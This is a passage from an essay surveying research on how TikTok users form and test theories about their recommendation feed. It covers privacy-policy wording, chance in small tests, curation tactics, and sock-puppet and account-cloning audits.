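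The phrase comes from California law. The California Consumer Privacy Act requires businesses to tell consumers which categories of personal information they collect, and gives consumers extra rights over categories it classes as sensitive. A bill signed in October 2023 added citizenship and immigration status to the sensitive categories from the start of 2024. DLA Piper's *California amends privacy law to tighten regulation of personal information* (2023) advised companies to review their practices and update their privacy policies where necessary.

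California's AB 947 was meant to protect immigrants. In its analysis of the bill, *AB 947 (Gabriel)* (2023), the state Senate Judiciary Committee noted that the Department of Homeland Security had bought huge amounts of data from private companies for enforcement, including location data to track people crossing the border. The bill's author argued that protecting information about ethnic origin was not enough. The law already covered the fact that someone had Slavic heritage, for instance, but not that they had applied for asylum because of the war in Ukraine. The bill would let people restrict what businesses did with such facts. Two years later, the disclosure that came with this protection alarmed those same people.

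TikTok gave the same explanation in a statement quoted by Social Media Today, saying that state laws define the categories and that it had included this type of language since 2024. It also changed the text. A version that the monitoring service ConductAtlas captured in March, in *Sensitive Personal Information Disclosure and Processing*, contains a sentence telling users that they may choose whether to include sensitive information in what they post, though immigration status is still on the list.

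The location clause did change. TikTok may now collect precise GPS data, which the 2024 policy ruled out, if the user turns on location services for the app. According to FindLaw, the pop-up said TikTok may collect this data "with your permission". The deputy director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, called this the "most stark" change, and warned in EPIC's *TikTok's new privacy policy is sparking a backlash* (2026) that precise data can show which floor of a building someone lives on. TikTok's users in Europe had been under similar terms since October 2025, according to Duong and Naidu's *TikTok rewrites all US terms following the transfer of its USA operations* (2026).

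In February, TikTok explained in *Introducing the Local Feed* (2026) that the data was for a separate tab showing nearby events, restaurants and creators. GPS sharing is off by default, open only to adults, and active only while the app is in use. For users who turn it on to get local videos, location is now a voluntary factor in Lutz and Aragon's sense. The location TikTok estimates from a SIM card or IP address is still involuntary, and this is the kind of location data its policy allowed in the year their study appeared.

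Biometric Update's *TikTok's updated privacy policy deepens concerns over user data* reports privacy experts' worry that a large platform could infer a person's legal status, even if the person chose not to reveal it, from their language, social connections, location and the videos they engage with. The article gives no evidence that TikTok does this, but the interviewees also listed friends and location. If TikTok could infer from these that someone was Latinx, as many interviewees believed, it might be able to infer other things too. A guess about legal status would be much less reliable, since a citizen and her undocumented cousin may have the same friends, live in the same street and watch the same videos. It could still do harm if the authorities acted on it.

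The January reaction doesn't prove that Lutz and Aragon's interviewees were wrong about their own feelings or that they changed their minds. The people who deleted TikTok came from every background, and nobody asked the 19 interviewees the same questions again. Users may care more about what the data is used for than how TikTok gets it. For the interviewees, being identified as Latinx meant seeing videos of samba challenges and Texan streets. In January 2026, people were imagining what would happen if immigration agents had the same information.

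Fiesler thinks companies should treat such fears as a sign of distrust rather than careless reading. Few people read privacy policies, and many of the policies require a college-level education to understand. Seen this way, the alarm was a folk theory like the others, because users explained the pop-up's wording with what they already believed about the company and the government. They were wrong about when the wording appeared and what it covered, but they had better grounds for suspecting that information they had posted for friends might reach someone else.

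## How users test their theories and what such tests can show

A user who thinks that liking Latinx videos brings in more of them can try to check this by liking one and watching the next couple of dozen videos. If she sees more Latinx content than usual, she concludes that the like worked. She can test anything else she controls in the same way, such as searching for a term, lingering on a video or swiping past it. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) cites earlier research on some TikTok users who deliberately interact with certain videos to find out what the algorithm favours, and others who try different wordings to find out what the app censors.

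Users can also compare feeds. Suppose two cousins do this and find that the one with a Hispanic surname on her profile gets more Mexican videos. They may credit the name, but they have also watched different things for years. Some of the difference may also be random. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the recommender has a random element, so even accounts with identical histories get different feeds.

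A second account starts without the user's viewing history. A user called García could open one under a nickname and see whether Mexican videos still turn up. If they do, TikTok didn't need the name on her profile to show them. If they don't, she can't tell whether the name or the history made the difference. TikTok may also have stored information that carries over to the new account. To guard against this, Kaplan and colleagues reset the advertising ID on each simulated phone and cleared the app's data before their experiments. The user also keeps her old viewing habits, so the new feed may soon look like the old one.

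### Everyday algorithm auditing

Some users' tests have found real problems. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title term for ordinary users detecting and investigating an algorithm's harmful behaviour while using it. They collected 15 cases and describe four stages: someone notices a problem, they tell other people, the group forms and tests hypotheses, and the company fixes the problem. Many cases stop before the last stage.

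One case began in September 2020, when a Twitter user posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and the preview showed only him, even after he flipped the picture. Others joined in, and one posted a long image with the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends. The preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that the software might be selecting McConnell for his red tie, so a tester swapped it with Obama's blue one, and the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter had said that it tested the software for bias before using it. After the users' tests, it promised to rely less on machine learning for cropping and to give people more control.

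Guests on the hotel site Booking.com found that giving a hotel the lowest mark on every question produced an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. They tried other combinations of marks to see whether the score could go lower. Booking.com later reduced the minimum to 1 and let guests choose the overall score themselves.

Owners of small businesses on the review site Yelp had less success, although many more people took notice. By 2011, they suspected that Yelp hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's forums, and customers posted reviews to see whether Yelp would hide them. Almost 700 lawsuits followed, but none succeeded, which Shen and colleagues attribute to a lack of scientific evidence.

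The Twitter users could change one thing at a time, repeat the test within minutes, and get a result that apparently didn't depend on who ran it. Anyone who doubted the result could post the same picture. A business owner on Yelp who refused to advertise couldn't see what would have happened to the same reviews if she had paid. TikTok users have the same problem, because a like becomes part of a user's history and she can't see the feed she would have had without it.

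Theories about identity also tend to be harder to prove. Shen and colleagues distinguish problems that a single instance can establish from those that require a comparison. When Google Photos labelled a picture of Black people "gorillas", one picture was enough, because the app should never do that. The researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name and saw an advertisement suggesting that she had an arrest record. To find out whether race had anything to do with it, she had to search for many names and compare the results statistically. The claim "TikTok shows me Mexican videos because of my surname" also requires a comparison, as does the belief, one of Shen and colleagues' cases, that the feed suppresses videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour.

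Ordinary users are often better than experts at noticing that something is wrong. One company spent months removing gender and racial bias from software that captions images, but learned from users only after release that the software was calling mosques and synagogues "churches". A user who has grown up in a community will notice things in a feed about it that a researcher wouldn't think to count, but finding the cause of a pattern takes a different skill.

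### How often chance looks like success

A user will sometimes see what she hoped to see even if the algorithm has not changed. Kaplan and colleagues found that an account with no history, which skipped every video, was shown 17 cooking videos out of 200, or 8.5%. Suppose a new user likes one cooking video and then counts the cooking videos among the next 20. At that rate, she would see 1.7 on average even if the like had no effect. If she sees four, she may decide that liking works, though she could have seen that many by chance.

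How often would this happen by chance? If each video independently has an 8.5% chance of being about cooking, the binomial formula gives the probability of seeing exactly k cooking videos:

P(k) = C(20, k) × 0.085^k × 0.915^(20 − k)

Here C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 20 videos are about cooking.

| Cooking videos among 20 | C(20, k) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 16.9% |
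| 1 | 20 | 31.4% |
| 2 | 190 | 27.7% |
| 3 | 1,140 | 15.5% |
| 3 or fewer | | 91.6% (before rounding) |
| 4 or more | | 8.4% |

So a like that has no effect will still appear to work about one time in twelve. If a user tries it on three separate occasions, the chance that it appears to work at least once is 1 − 0.916³, or about 23%. If a thousand people each try it once, about 84 will see four or more cooking videos, and those people will have an apparent result to post about.

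The same test can also miss a real effect. If the like doubled the rate to 17%, she would see four or more cooking videos only about 45% of the time, so more than half of the people who tried it would probably conclude that likes make little difference.

A longer count would be a much better test. Over 200 videos, she would expect 17 about cooking if the like did nothing and 34 if it doubled the rate. She would see 26 or more about 2% of the time if the like did nothing and about 95% of the time if it doubled the rate. But few people would count 200 videos, and doing so would change the feed, because she would get more cooking videos if she watched them and fewer if she skipped them.

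Small counts are more informative when the topic is rare. At a starting rate of 1.5%, as Kaplan and colleagues found for sports betting, two or more videos among 20 would appear by chance only about 4% of the time. An Afrolatinx user who rarely sees Afrolatinx videos therefore has better reason to take a sudden run of them seriously, though she still wouldn't know what caused it.

These figures are approximate because videos in a real feed are not independent. If TikTok sends related videos in clusters, lucky runs will be more common than the formula implies. Its rule against showing very similar videos together will make them less common. Most users also don't know their starting rate, because they start paying attention only after they have liked something and remember only roughly how much Latinx content they saw before.

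### Other reasons for a change in the feed

Even when a change in the feed is too large to be luck, the user may credit the wrong behaviour, because she rarely changes just one. Liking a video, for example, means stopping on it, which adds to her watch time. Someone who has decided to get more Latinx content will probably follow creators, search and linger in the same week. Everyone Lutz and Aragon interviewed both liked videos and followed creators, so none of them could easily have separated the effects of the two.

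Users can also misread their tests because TikTok mixes in videos from outside their known interests, a practice called exploration. A user can like a quinceañera video only because TikTok showed it to her, and TikTok may already have been about to show her several more. When those arrive, her like seems to have caused them. Masood and colleagues mention research that combined users' browsing histories with bot accounts to study how TikTok balances exploration against showing more of what already works.

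Effects may also be slow. If a like takes a day to affect the feed, the user may credit whatever she did just before the feed changed. She may also give up on an action that works only in combination with others. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), researchers had test accounts passively watch large numbers of left-leaning or right-leaning election videos, but this alone didn't make the feeds meaningfully partisan. A user who ran the same test might decide that watch time doesn't matter, although it clearly does in other experiments.

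Memory makes these problems worse. A user who likes a Mexican video and then sees another is likely to notice it and overlook the forty unrelated videos around it. She is likely to remember the times when her theory worked, much as viewers forget the "if you see this" videos that don't describe them.

Sometimes the feed changes for everyone. In June 2026, the Chinese social media app Xiaohongshu launched a World Cup channel, and many users thought their community was filling up with men. *Making Sense of Audience Change* (Zhou and Zhou, 2026) analysed 262 comments about this. Some blamed the company's wish for new audiences, and others blamed the algorithm or other users. Those who blamed the algorithm mostly suggested technical measures, while those who blamed people more often suggested enforcing the community's norms. These users could point to a public event, but most changes to a recommender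 are not announced. Even in this case, someone who had started liking football videos that month could easily have thought her own likes had changed her feed.

Platforms also run experiments, called A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of the software, normally without knowing which version they have. On 19 August 2026, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal wrote to TikTok about one of these tests. According to Reddick (2026), in *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, TikTok had changed its algorithm to stop people from repeatedly seeing videos on harmful subjects, but had withheld the change from a control group of about 10% of users. Bloomberg had reported this from a confidential company review of the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old in the control group who killed himself in February 2022. The review found that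 the protection had not applied to him "by design". TikTok told Bloomberg that it continued to invest in safety. The group contained 15 million US users, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *TikTok's safety experiment*, and the senators gave the company until 1 September to answer 13 questions.

The letter was about children's safety, but the experiment also shows why comparing feeds is unreliable. Two friends could both have tapped "Not Interested" on sad videos, and one might have seen fewer of them while the other, in the control group, did not. Neither could have known there was a control group, so they would probably have attributed the difference to something they had done. TikTok could measure the effect of its change because it could compare users who had the change with millions who did not.

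### When people can predict an algorithm

People can learn to predict some algorithms just by watching what they do. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue that this is possible, however complicated the software, when an algorithm meets three conditions. It must be available, meaning the idea behind it comes readily to mind; compact, meaning it amounts to a single idea; and aligned, meaning it applies that idea as the person would.

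One study tested whether people could work out how a feed was ranked. It involved 1,250 people in the United States and 25 ways of ranking political posts from Twitter. Each participant saw a feed ranked in one of these ways, with no explanation. They then practised on pairs of new posts, guessing which would rank higher and learning the right answer each time. In the final round, they guessed without being told the answers.

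| Ranking rule | Condition it fails |
|---|---|
| Most likes | None |
| Most toxic, as scored by a machine-learning model | None |
| Most commas relative to other punctuation | Available: few people think of commas |
| Best or worst writing first, depending on a post's likes | Compact: it combines two opposite rules |
| Most likes, with random errors added | Aligned: the errors make it depart from its own rule |

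Participants guessed correctly 85% of the time when the rule met all three conditions and 54% of the time when it didn't. Random guessing would give 50%. Some of this gap was inevitable, since nobody can predict random errors. Meeting only one or two of the conditions brought no significant improvement, which is more informative. Participants also predicted the hardest rule that met all three conditions much more accurately (79.6%) than the easiest of the other rules (61.6%).

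Some people predicted well with the wrong theory. One participant ranked shorter posts first and was right 87% of the time, although the actual rule was a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Length happened to correlate with that ratio in that set of posts. Similarly, the Tejana woman's location theory predicts Texan videos quite well, whether or not it is true.

Other participants added factors to their theory when it failed. One started with the idea that newer posts came first, got some practice questions wrong, added replies, likes and retweets, and then wondered whether political content mattered too. More than 50 participants described adjusting their theories like this. They rarely said how the factors combined, so almost any result could be made to fit the theory. The same problem arises when TikTok users attribute what they are shown to their likes, friends, location and surname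 all at once.

Participants also tended to favor explanations based on features they could see. When the rule had nothing to do with engagement, 44% still thought it involved likes, views or something similar. Popowski and colleagues class time spent on a post as a hidden feature, which may be why everyone in Lutz and Aragon's study named likes but watch time is missing from the study's list of factors.

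Popowski and colleagues didn't test TikTok or any other personalized feed, so how far TikTok meets their conditions is a matter of judgement. The general idea that the feed "picks what I like" is available to everybody, but the most important signal behind it is hidden. The recommender isn't compact, because even if a user groups likes, comments and watching together as engagement, the feed also depends on region, variety, exploration and whatever experiment she is in. Popowski and colleagues expect many real platforms to fail this condition, and think this failure fits the confusion researchers have found among TikTok and Facebook users. Alignment is partial, because what a user enjoys usually matches what she watches for a long time, but not always.

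Users should therefore be fairly good at predicting that they will get more of what they have been watching. They will be much worse at identifying which like, friend or surname was responsible, which is what most of the theories in Lutz and Aragon's study are about. More time on the app might help, since the people in the experiment had only about 20 minutes. But those participants were studying a fixed rule, and during practice they found out immediately whether each guess was right. TikTok users get no such feedback, and the recommender may change while they are still working it out.

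## What users do to keep wanted content and remove the rest

People who believe that their behaviour shapes their feed often start to manage that behaviour, which researchers call curation. All 19 of Lutz and Aragon's interviewees did this to keep seeing Latinx videos, and they saw it as a responsibility. The Cuban immigrant who wanted to keep up his Spanish said he would "go out of [his] way" to follow Hispanic accounts that appeared in his feed. His routine depends on the recommender, because he follows accounts that the feed has already shown him. Each follow takes little effort, but he has to keep doing it for as long as he wants to practise his Spanish on TikTok.

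Interviews can't show that a belief about the algorithm led to the behaviour, since people also like videos because they enjoy them. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) tested this with a custom-built music player. The researchers told some participants that its algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes, and others that it mainly used dwell time, meaning how long someone stays with an item. The first group used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as the second. The experiment didn't use TikTok, and participants were given a theory instead of working it out themselves, but their beliefs about the algorithm still changed what they did.

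The researchers model a user who considers both how much she likes an item and how her reaction will affect later recommendations. Such a user may skip a gossip video she would enjoy because she expects that watching it would bring two weeks of gossip. She may also sit through a dull interview in Spanish to get more videos in Spanish. In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said they did this on real platforms, and some said they ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it.

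### A routine that never settles

Deliberate steps can become habits, but for some users they don't. Simpson, Hamann and Semaan (2022), in *How to Tame "Your" Algorithm*, interviewed 16 LGBTQ+ TikTok users in 2020 about why they had taken up the app and what made it hard to fit into their lives. They analysed the answers with domestication theory, which media researchers developed to explain how households make a new technology, such as a television, their own.

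The theory has four stages. In appropriation, people acquire the technology. In objectification, they give it a place among their possessions and decide what it is for. In incorporation, they make it part of their daily routine, and in conversion, they make it part of how they present themselves to others. A queer TikTok user might download the app during a lockdown, come to think of it as the place for queer videos, watch it every night in bed, and then tell friends which "side" of TikTok she is on.

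The 16 participants enjoyed the app but felt that they never fully made it their own. Unlike a television, the feed changes in response to use, and participants felt that one unusual click, or a few seconds too long on the wrong video, could change it significantly. Simpson says in the University of Colorado's *CMCI researchers dive into 'dual experience' of LGBTQ users on TikTok* that people "have to be constantly vigilant", so they can never use the app without thinking about the algorithm.

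Vigilant users didn't always get the videos they wanted either. An Indigenous participant enjoyed seeing people from tribal communities, but when she followed Indigenous content, TikTok also showed her people appropriating her culture. Her follows seem to have brought her videos on the subject, but she also cared who made them and why. A Black college student in the Midwest reached what she called gay TikTok and found it was basically white.

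Simpson and colleagues explain the poor fit through the idea of a moral economy, which in domestication theory means a household's own sense of what is valuable and proper. People normally make a technology conform to this sense, but TikTok's users can't fully do so because they don't control the version of themselves that the system builds from their clicks. An earlier paper, *For You, or For"You"?* (Simpson and Semaan, 2021), also based on interviews with 16 LGBTQ+ users, found that the feed both affirmed and violated people's identities. Users developed their own ways of dealing with the violations, which Simpson and Semaan treat as a form of resilience.

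By contrast, users in the Costa Rican focus groups, held the same year, stopped intervening once the feed suited them and let the algorithm choose. The difference may come from the researchers' questions, or from how much a bad recommendation matters to the user. An unwanted wrestling video is a small nuisance to someone who opened the app to relax. A video mocking trans people is much worse for a trans user who opened it to be among people like herself, so she has more reason to be careful about what she clicks on.

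### Watching on purpose

If a few extra seconds on a video can alter the feed, users have a reason to control how long they watch. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* that the usual division into explicit and implicit signals does not account for this. Watch time counts as implicit, a by-product of ordinary use, but a person can let a video play to the end so that the system will register it.

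Li and colleagues divide implicit feedback into two types. Intentional implicit feedback is behaviour that users consciously perform to influence recommendations, knowing that the platform may infer their interests from it. Unintentional implicit feedback is natural use with no such aim. One participant already saw plenty of badminton videos and had recently become interested in snowboarding, so he deliberately spent longer on snowboarding videos. The platform would have recorded the same watch time if he had simply been absorbed in them.

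The researchers interviewed 34 people in Mandarin between December 2022 and April 2023. Most were aged 18 to 25. Twenty-nine used Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, 24 used Xiaohongshu, and only one used TikTok. The table lists the main ways they tried to influence their feeds.

| Behaviour | Type | Aim | Participants (of 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking a post "Not interested" | Explicit | Less of it | 21 |
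| Ignoring a post or swiping past it | Intentional implicit | Less of it | 20 |
| Starting a new search | Intentional implicit | More of something | 19 |
| Clicking on a post or its comments | Intentional implicit | More of it | 14 |
| Leaving the app for a while or switching to another | Intentional implicit | Less of the current mix | 12 |
| Using or following hashtags | Explicit | More of it | 4 |
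| Staying longer on a post | Intentional implicit | More of it | 4 |
| Liking a post | Intentional implicit | More of it | 2 |
| Following a user | Intentional implicit | More of it | 2 |
| Talking aloud so that the app will overhear | Intentional implicit | More of it | 1 |

Unlike Lutz and Aragon, Li and colleagues counted likes separately by reason. Only two of their 34 participants described liking posts to steer the feed, and only two described following people for that purpose. More often, participants liked and followed to show appreciation. The gap between these numbers and Lutz and Aragon's 19 out of 19 probably overstates the real difference, because Lutz and Aragon's interviewer asked specifically why people saw Latinx videos, while Li and colleagues counted only what participants brought up.

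One participant who followed accounts to influence her feed had followed 6,000 of them. She compared them to seeds and said she had no interest in remembering their names. The Cuban immigrant follows accounts both to get Spanish content in his feed and to stay in touch with the culture.

Like many of Lutz and Aragon's interviewees, one participant believed that apps were eavesdropping, and spoke loudly about topics of interest to get videos about them. Users can thus deliberately try to use a factor they normally don't control, whether or not apps are actually recording them.

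Participants used different kinds of feedback for different goals. In 24 of the 29 instances where they wanted more variety, they used intentional implicit feedback, mostly by searching for something new. In 10 of the 12 instances where they wanted to remove inappropriate posts, they used explicit feedback, which they considered quicker and more direct. Those who wanted a better match with their interests used both.

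Two participants had ethical reasons for not tapping "Not interested". One believed that if many people marked a subject this way, posts about it might not reach people who needed them. The other felt that some posts were "facets of the real world" and didn't deserve to be marked that way. Both swiped past instead. A Salvadoran viewer who finds a small Salvadoran creator dull might also hesitate to tap the button, because she thinks it affects the creator's reach as well as her own feed.

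The weakness of intentional implicit feedback is that the platform can't distinguish it from the unintentional kind. One woman searched for exam centres and got posts about good-luck rituals, which made her anxious. Another had searched many times for the anime *Haikyuu!!*, and her feed was still full of it after she had moved on and searched for a different series. Such mistakes are hard to reverse. Boeker and Urman point out in *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) that users can easily undo a like or a follow but cannot "unwatch" a video.

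### Trying to get rid of a subject

Vera and Ghosh's *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search* (2025) is based on interviews with 14 current and former TikTok users who were repeatedly shown videos they didn't want. The interviews took place between December 2022 and February 2023. In the recruitment survey, the videos people said they consistently tried to avoid included wedding videos, conspiracy theories, sexually suggestive clips known as thirst traps, and "that girl" videos, in which young women get up at five, drink green juice and work out. One person wanted to stop seeing videos on Pakistani culture. Vera and Ghosh don't report that person's background, but users clearly may want to remove content about an ethnic group.

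Several participants blamed the videos on a single search. One said a search had filled the feed for five weeks, and another had been getting videos about antibiotics ever since a friend borrowed his phone to look up a health problem. Others thought they had left the phone on a table while a video looped. Nearly all who had friends on TikTok suspected that those friends' tastes were influencing their own feeds.

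Nine of the 14 users scrolled quickly past unwanted videos so that TikTok would record as little watch time as possible. This takes the least effort, since everyone has to scroll anyway. Four gave more attention to what they wanted by rewatching favourite videos, commenting on them or searching for replacements. One followed Black creators who made videos about racial justice, in order to get more videos like theirs.

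The methods that took more effort were partly successful at best. Two people filtered keywords, which hides videos tagged with those words. One of them blocked "marriage", "engaged", "bride", "bridesmaids" and several more. Videos with those words disappeared, but wedding videos with other hashtags kept coming. The filter probably acted only on the words attached to each video, while the recommender still had a viewing history that suggested an interest in weddings.

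Blocking an account removed its videos, but other creators made similar ones. One man kept seeing a creator he disliked and found that the creator had set up new accounts. Another wanted to block several creators, but his wife, who makes videos herself, asked him not to because it wasn't the creators' fault. Some participants reported videos because they believed reporting sent a stronger signal than other buttons. Another participant kept track of whom he had followed and when, and unfollowed accounts that seemed to have changed his feed. People who unfollowed accounts expected any effect to take a while.

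Vera and Ghosh use the term algorithmic persistence for unwanted content that keeps coming even after users have put significant effort into resisting it. One participant who couldn't get rid of "that girl" videos eventually deleted her account. DeVito's queer participants were willing to adapt to a platform as long as it served what they saw as its purpose, and Vera and Ghosh suggest that persistence may weaken users' belief that it does. If a user concludes that the feed is resisting her on purpose, she has little reason to try a better tactic.

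The study can't show how often tactics fail, because it recruited people with a lasting complaint, and anyone who had quickly got rid of unwanted videos was unlikely to take part. Only two participants used "Not Interested", which they had found hard to locate. Kaplan and colleagues also describe the button as buried in the interface, although it was the most effective explicit signal in their tests. Some unwanted content may therefore have persisted because people used weaker tools. Li and colleagues' participants used the equivalent button far more, but they still found that it often took several attempts. One of them thought the platform was testing her by cutting the unwanted posts a little at a time to see whether she noticed.

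Removing a subject may also be harder than adding one, because a user can search for more Peruvian videos at any time but must usually wait for one to appear before she can reject it. Finding the right button then takes a few seconds, while the video keeps playing. She also can't see how much earlier watching she has to outweigh.

Twelve of Li and colleagues' 34 participants stopped using an app or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer suited them, and some meant this as a signal to the system. One wanted to let the system "cool down". Another got a flood of posts about AI after watching a couple of videos about OpenAI. He stayed away for a time and saw fewer when he came back. He attributed this to his absence, though the number might have fallen anyway.

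### Resistance that stays within the app

Almost everything described so far uses functions that the platform provides. Hui Lin (2025), in *Oscillation Between Resist and to Not?*, takes this as a sign that user resistance is limited. The study combined a walk-through of Douyin's screens and functions with diaries and interviews from 31 participants. Participants said they were annoyed that the algorithm simplified them, that the company exploited them commercially, and that the feed set a political agenda. But their behavior often contradicted these complaints, and they went back and forth between resisting and not resisting.

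According to Lin, people put up with Douyin's irritations because they still wanted what it offered them socially and culturally. They were also resigned to strict regulation and censorship. Lin concludes that their resistance was mostly continuous negotiation within the app's intended uses rather than something that could disrupt the power behind it.

Three of Li and colleagues' participants went further than most and turned off personalization altogether, which Xiaohongshu allows. Two of them did so with privacy in mind. All three eventually turned it back on because the feed had become much less relevant and engaging. The experience led one of them to see personalization as a way to save time.

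*Resisting by being invisible* (2026), also about Douyin, takes the opposite view. It builds on the political scientist James C. Scott, who argued that people without power seldom revolt openly and instead resist in small, deniable ways, such as working slowly or pretending not to understand. On this view, a Douyin user's skipping of certain videos may count as resistance precisely because nobody would notice it.

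Everyone on Douyin skips videos, so counting any swipe as resistance fails to distinguish people who object to the system from people who are bored. Lin's approach handles this better because it compares what people say they object to with what they do over time. But the political part of Lin's explanation may not apply to TikTok users in the United States. They don't face the same censorship, and they had something to protest by leaving in January 2026, when uninstalls jumped. The other part fits them well, because Lutz and Aragon's interviewees had found few other places with as much Latinx content.

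### Agency or unpaid work

Researchers also disagree about what to call the effort users put into their feeds. Some call it agency, because users work out how a system treats them and use that knowledge to get something better. Others call it unpaid labour, because a feed that fits better gives users a reason to stay longer, which increases TikTok's advertising income.

The case that users have agency rests partly on how they feel about the results. Most of Lutz and Aragon's survey respondents said the feed made them happy, and the interviewees believed their own efforts had contributed to this. Li and colleagues argue that people will feel more in control if they see the feed respond to something they did on purpose. In a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, Mohan Dong found that frequent users, and those who felt they knew more about the algorithm, reported using more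 tactics to steer their feeds. Satisfied users were also more likely than dissatisfied ones to report evasive tactics, which Dong had not expected. This suggests that people curate even when nothing has gone wrong. The finding doesn't show that curating made them satisfied, since people whose efforts failed may have left, as the woman with the "that girl" videos did.

The labour reading is right that this activity has value for the company. One of Li and colleagues' participants said that marking repetitive posts "Not interested" made the feed more diverse and so encouraged people to spend more time on the platform. Some TikTok users try to direct this value towards particular people, needs and causes instead. Maris, Caplan and Thach (2025), in *Taking back and giving back on TikTok*, analysed 192 videos in which creators and viewers cooperate to do this. Viewers who join in presumably think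 their engagement is worth something to someone.

How much curation feels like work varies a lot. Swiping past a video takes no effort, drawing up a list of wedding words takes some, and skipping videos one enjoys means giving up a pleasure to shape the feed. A conference paper from August 2026, *Interpretive Labor and the Embodied Cost of Folk Theories*, reports that fan creators on Chinese platforms often found it physically and emotionally draining to work around censorship. It warns against celebrating folk theories as empowerment while overlooking this exhaustion. Curation is presumably less draining for viewers, since creators have posts and audiences to lose. The closest parallel among viewers is the constant vigilance that Simpson and colleagues describe.

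Lutz and Aragon use the word "labor" in another sense. They draw on research about identity work, the effort people put into arranging their routines, communities and media to affirm who they are. People did this long before TikTok, for example by joining a dance group or keeping up a language with relatives. The Cuban immigrant benefits from his follows in the same way, and it would be strange to call his Spanish practice work for TikTok, even though TikTok profits from it.

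Better tools would save users some of the work of shaping their feeds. According to *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), most of the controls that platforms offer are for removing content. Someone who wants more videos from her own community has few direct ways to ask for them, so she must show interest by following accounts, searching and watching for longer.

Researchers have tried alternatives on Bluesky, a social network where people can build their own feeds or adopt other people's. In *PILOT* (2025), participants could steer a feed with quick reactions, written rules or ordinary language, and could inspect the preferences the system had stored. The more powerful controls did not always take more effort. Participants found them easier when they could understand what the system had recorded and check what it did. TikTok users can do little of this and spend much of their effort guessing.

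Users would still have some work to do even with better controls. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) points out that people have to keep adjusting such tools as their interests change, which fits poorly with an app they open for entertainment. One proposal is to let people hand the job to others they trust. For example, a group of Afrolatinx volunteers could maintain a feed for anyone who wanted it. A few people who had chosen the work would then do it, though they too might be unpaid.

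Some users have to do more than others to get the same result. Mexican interviewees in Lutz and Aragon's study frequently saw videos specific to Mexicans or Mexican Americans, while the Afrolatinx interviewees had to search for videos about people like themselves. The Black student on gay TikTok was in a similar position. Their searching is agency, since it gets them videos they want, but it is also the best evidence for the labour reading, because they have to look for the kind of videos that the recommender shows others without a search. Nobody has measured how large the difference is. A study could ask Mexican and Afrolatinx users to log every search, follow and "Not Interested" for a month, and compare how much each group had to do to get a feed it was happy with.

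## How users' beliefs compare with controlled measurements

Researchers have tested some of users' beliefs about the feed, mostly by having software run TikTok accounts and recording what the feed shows. Their results support the general belief that behaviour shapes the feed, and show that the user's country also affects it. They contradict the belief that a like changes the next few videos. None of the audits described here tested whether surnames or messages from friends affect the feed. Lutz and Aragon's interviewees did not include watch time among the factors they listed, although it is one of the strongest signals researchers have measured.

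### Two ways of measuring a feed

In a sock-puppet audit, researchers create accounts, script their behavior, and compare accounts that differ in one respect. For example, two new accounts might scroll through the same number of videos at the same speed, but only one presses like on cat videos. If their feeds differ more than those of two accounts that behave identically, the likes caused the extra difference.

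Controlled measurements need a comparison between identical accounts because TikTok's feeds are partly random. In the summer of 2021, Boeker and Urman ran pairs of accounts that did the same things, and about two thirds of the videos in one feed did not appear in the other.

Scripted accounts are poor imitations of people. They usually have one interest that never fades, and no friends. TikTok also tries to remove them. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated much of the 2021 work in January and February 2025. TikTok banned five of their accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards. In Italy it banned accounts so quickly that the researchers had to drop the country from the audit.

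Donated viewing histories come from real users, who can download a file from TikTok that lists the videos they have watched and when each one started. If one video started at 12:12:12 and the next at 12:12:24, the person watched the first for about 12 seconds. A file can cover months of ordinary use, which no sock puppet can imitate. But it records only the feed the person had, not what she would have seen if she hadn't liked a certain video, so it is weak evidence about causes.

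*TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds of data. Mosnar and colleagues report its finding that only about 30 to 50% of videos matched a user's interests and past activity. The data donors were a small group and may not be typical of TikTok's users.

### What watching and skipping do

Kaplan and colleagues did the most careful test of watching and skipping. Earlier audits mostly used TikTok's website, although about two thirds of its traffic comes from mobile devices. Kaplan and colleagues ran the mobile app on Android phones emulated in software and worked out how to copy an account's history.

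The app regularly sends messages to TikTok about what the user has watched. In a method they call cloning, the researchers recorded one account's messages, altered them so that they seemed to come from a new account, and sent them again. TikTok then treated the new account as if it had watched the same videos. To check this, the researchers made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos. All four got cooking videos at about the same rate as the original, and far more often than three accounts with no history did. Cloning lets researchers test different behavior on accounts with the same history, which ordinary users can't do.

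Each experiment had three phases of 200 videos. In the first, an account searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, then scrolled through the For You feed, watching videos on the topic in full and skipping the others within two seconds. A baseline account skipped everything. In the second phase, clones of the first account signalled that they had lost interest by either skipping videos on the topic or marking them "Not Interested". In the third, some of these clones went back to watching the topic. The researchers counted a relapse if an account that resumed watching was shown significantly more videos on the topic than an otherwise identical account that kept rejecting them. They ran the sequence five times for each topic.

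| Topic | Baseline share | Share after showing interest | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

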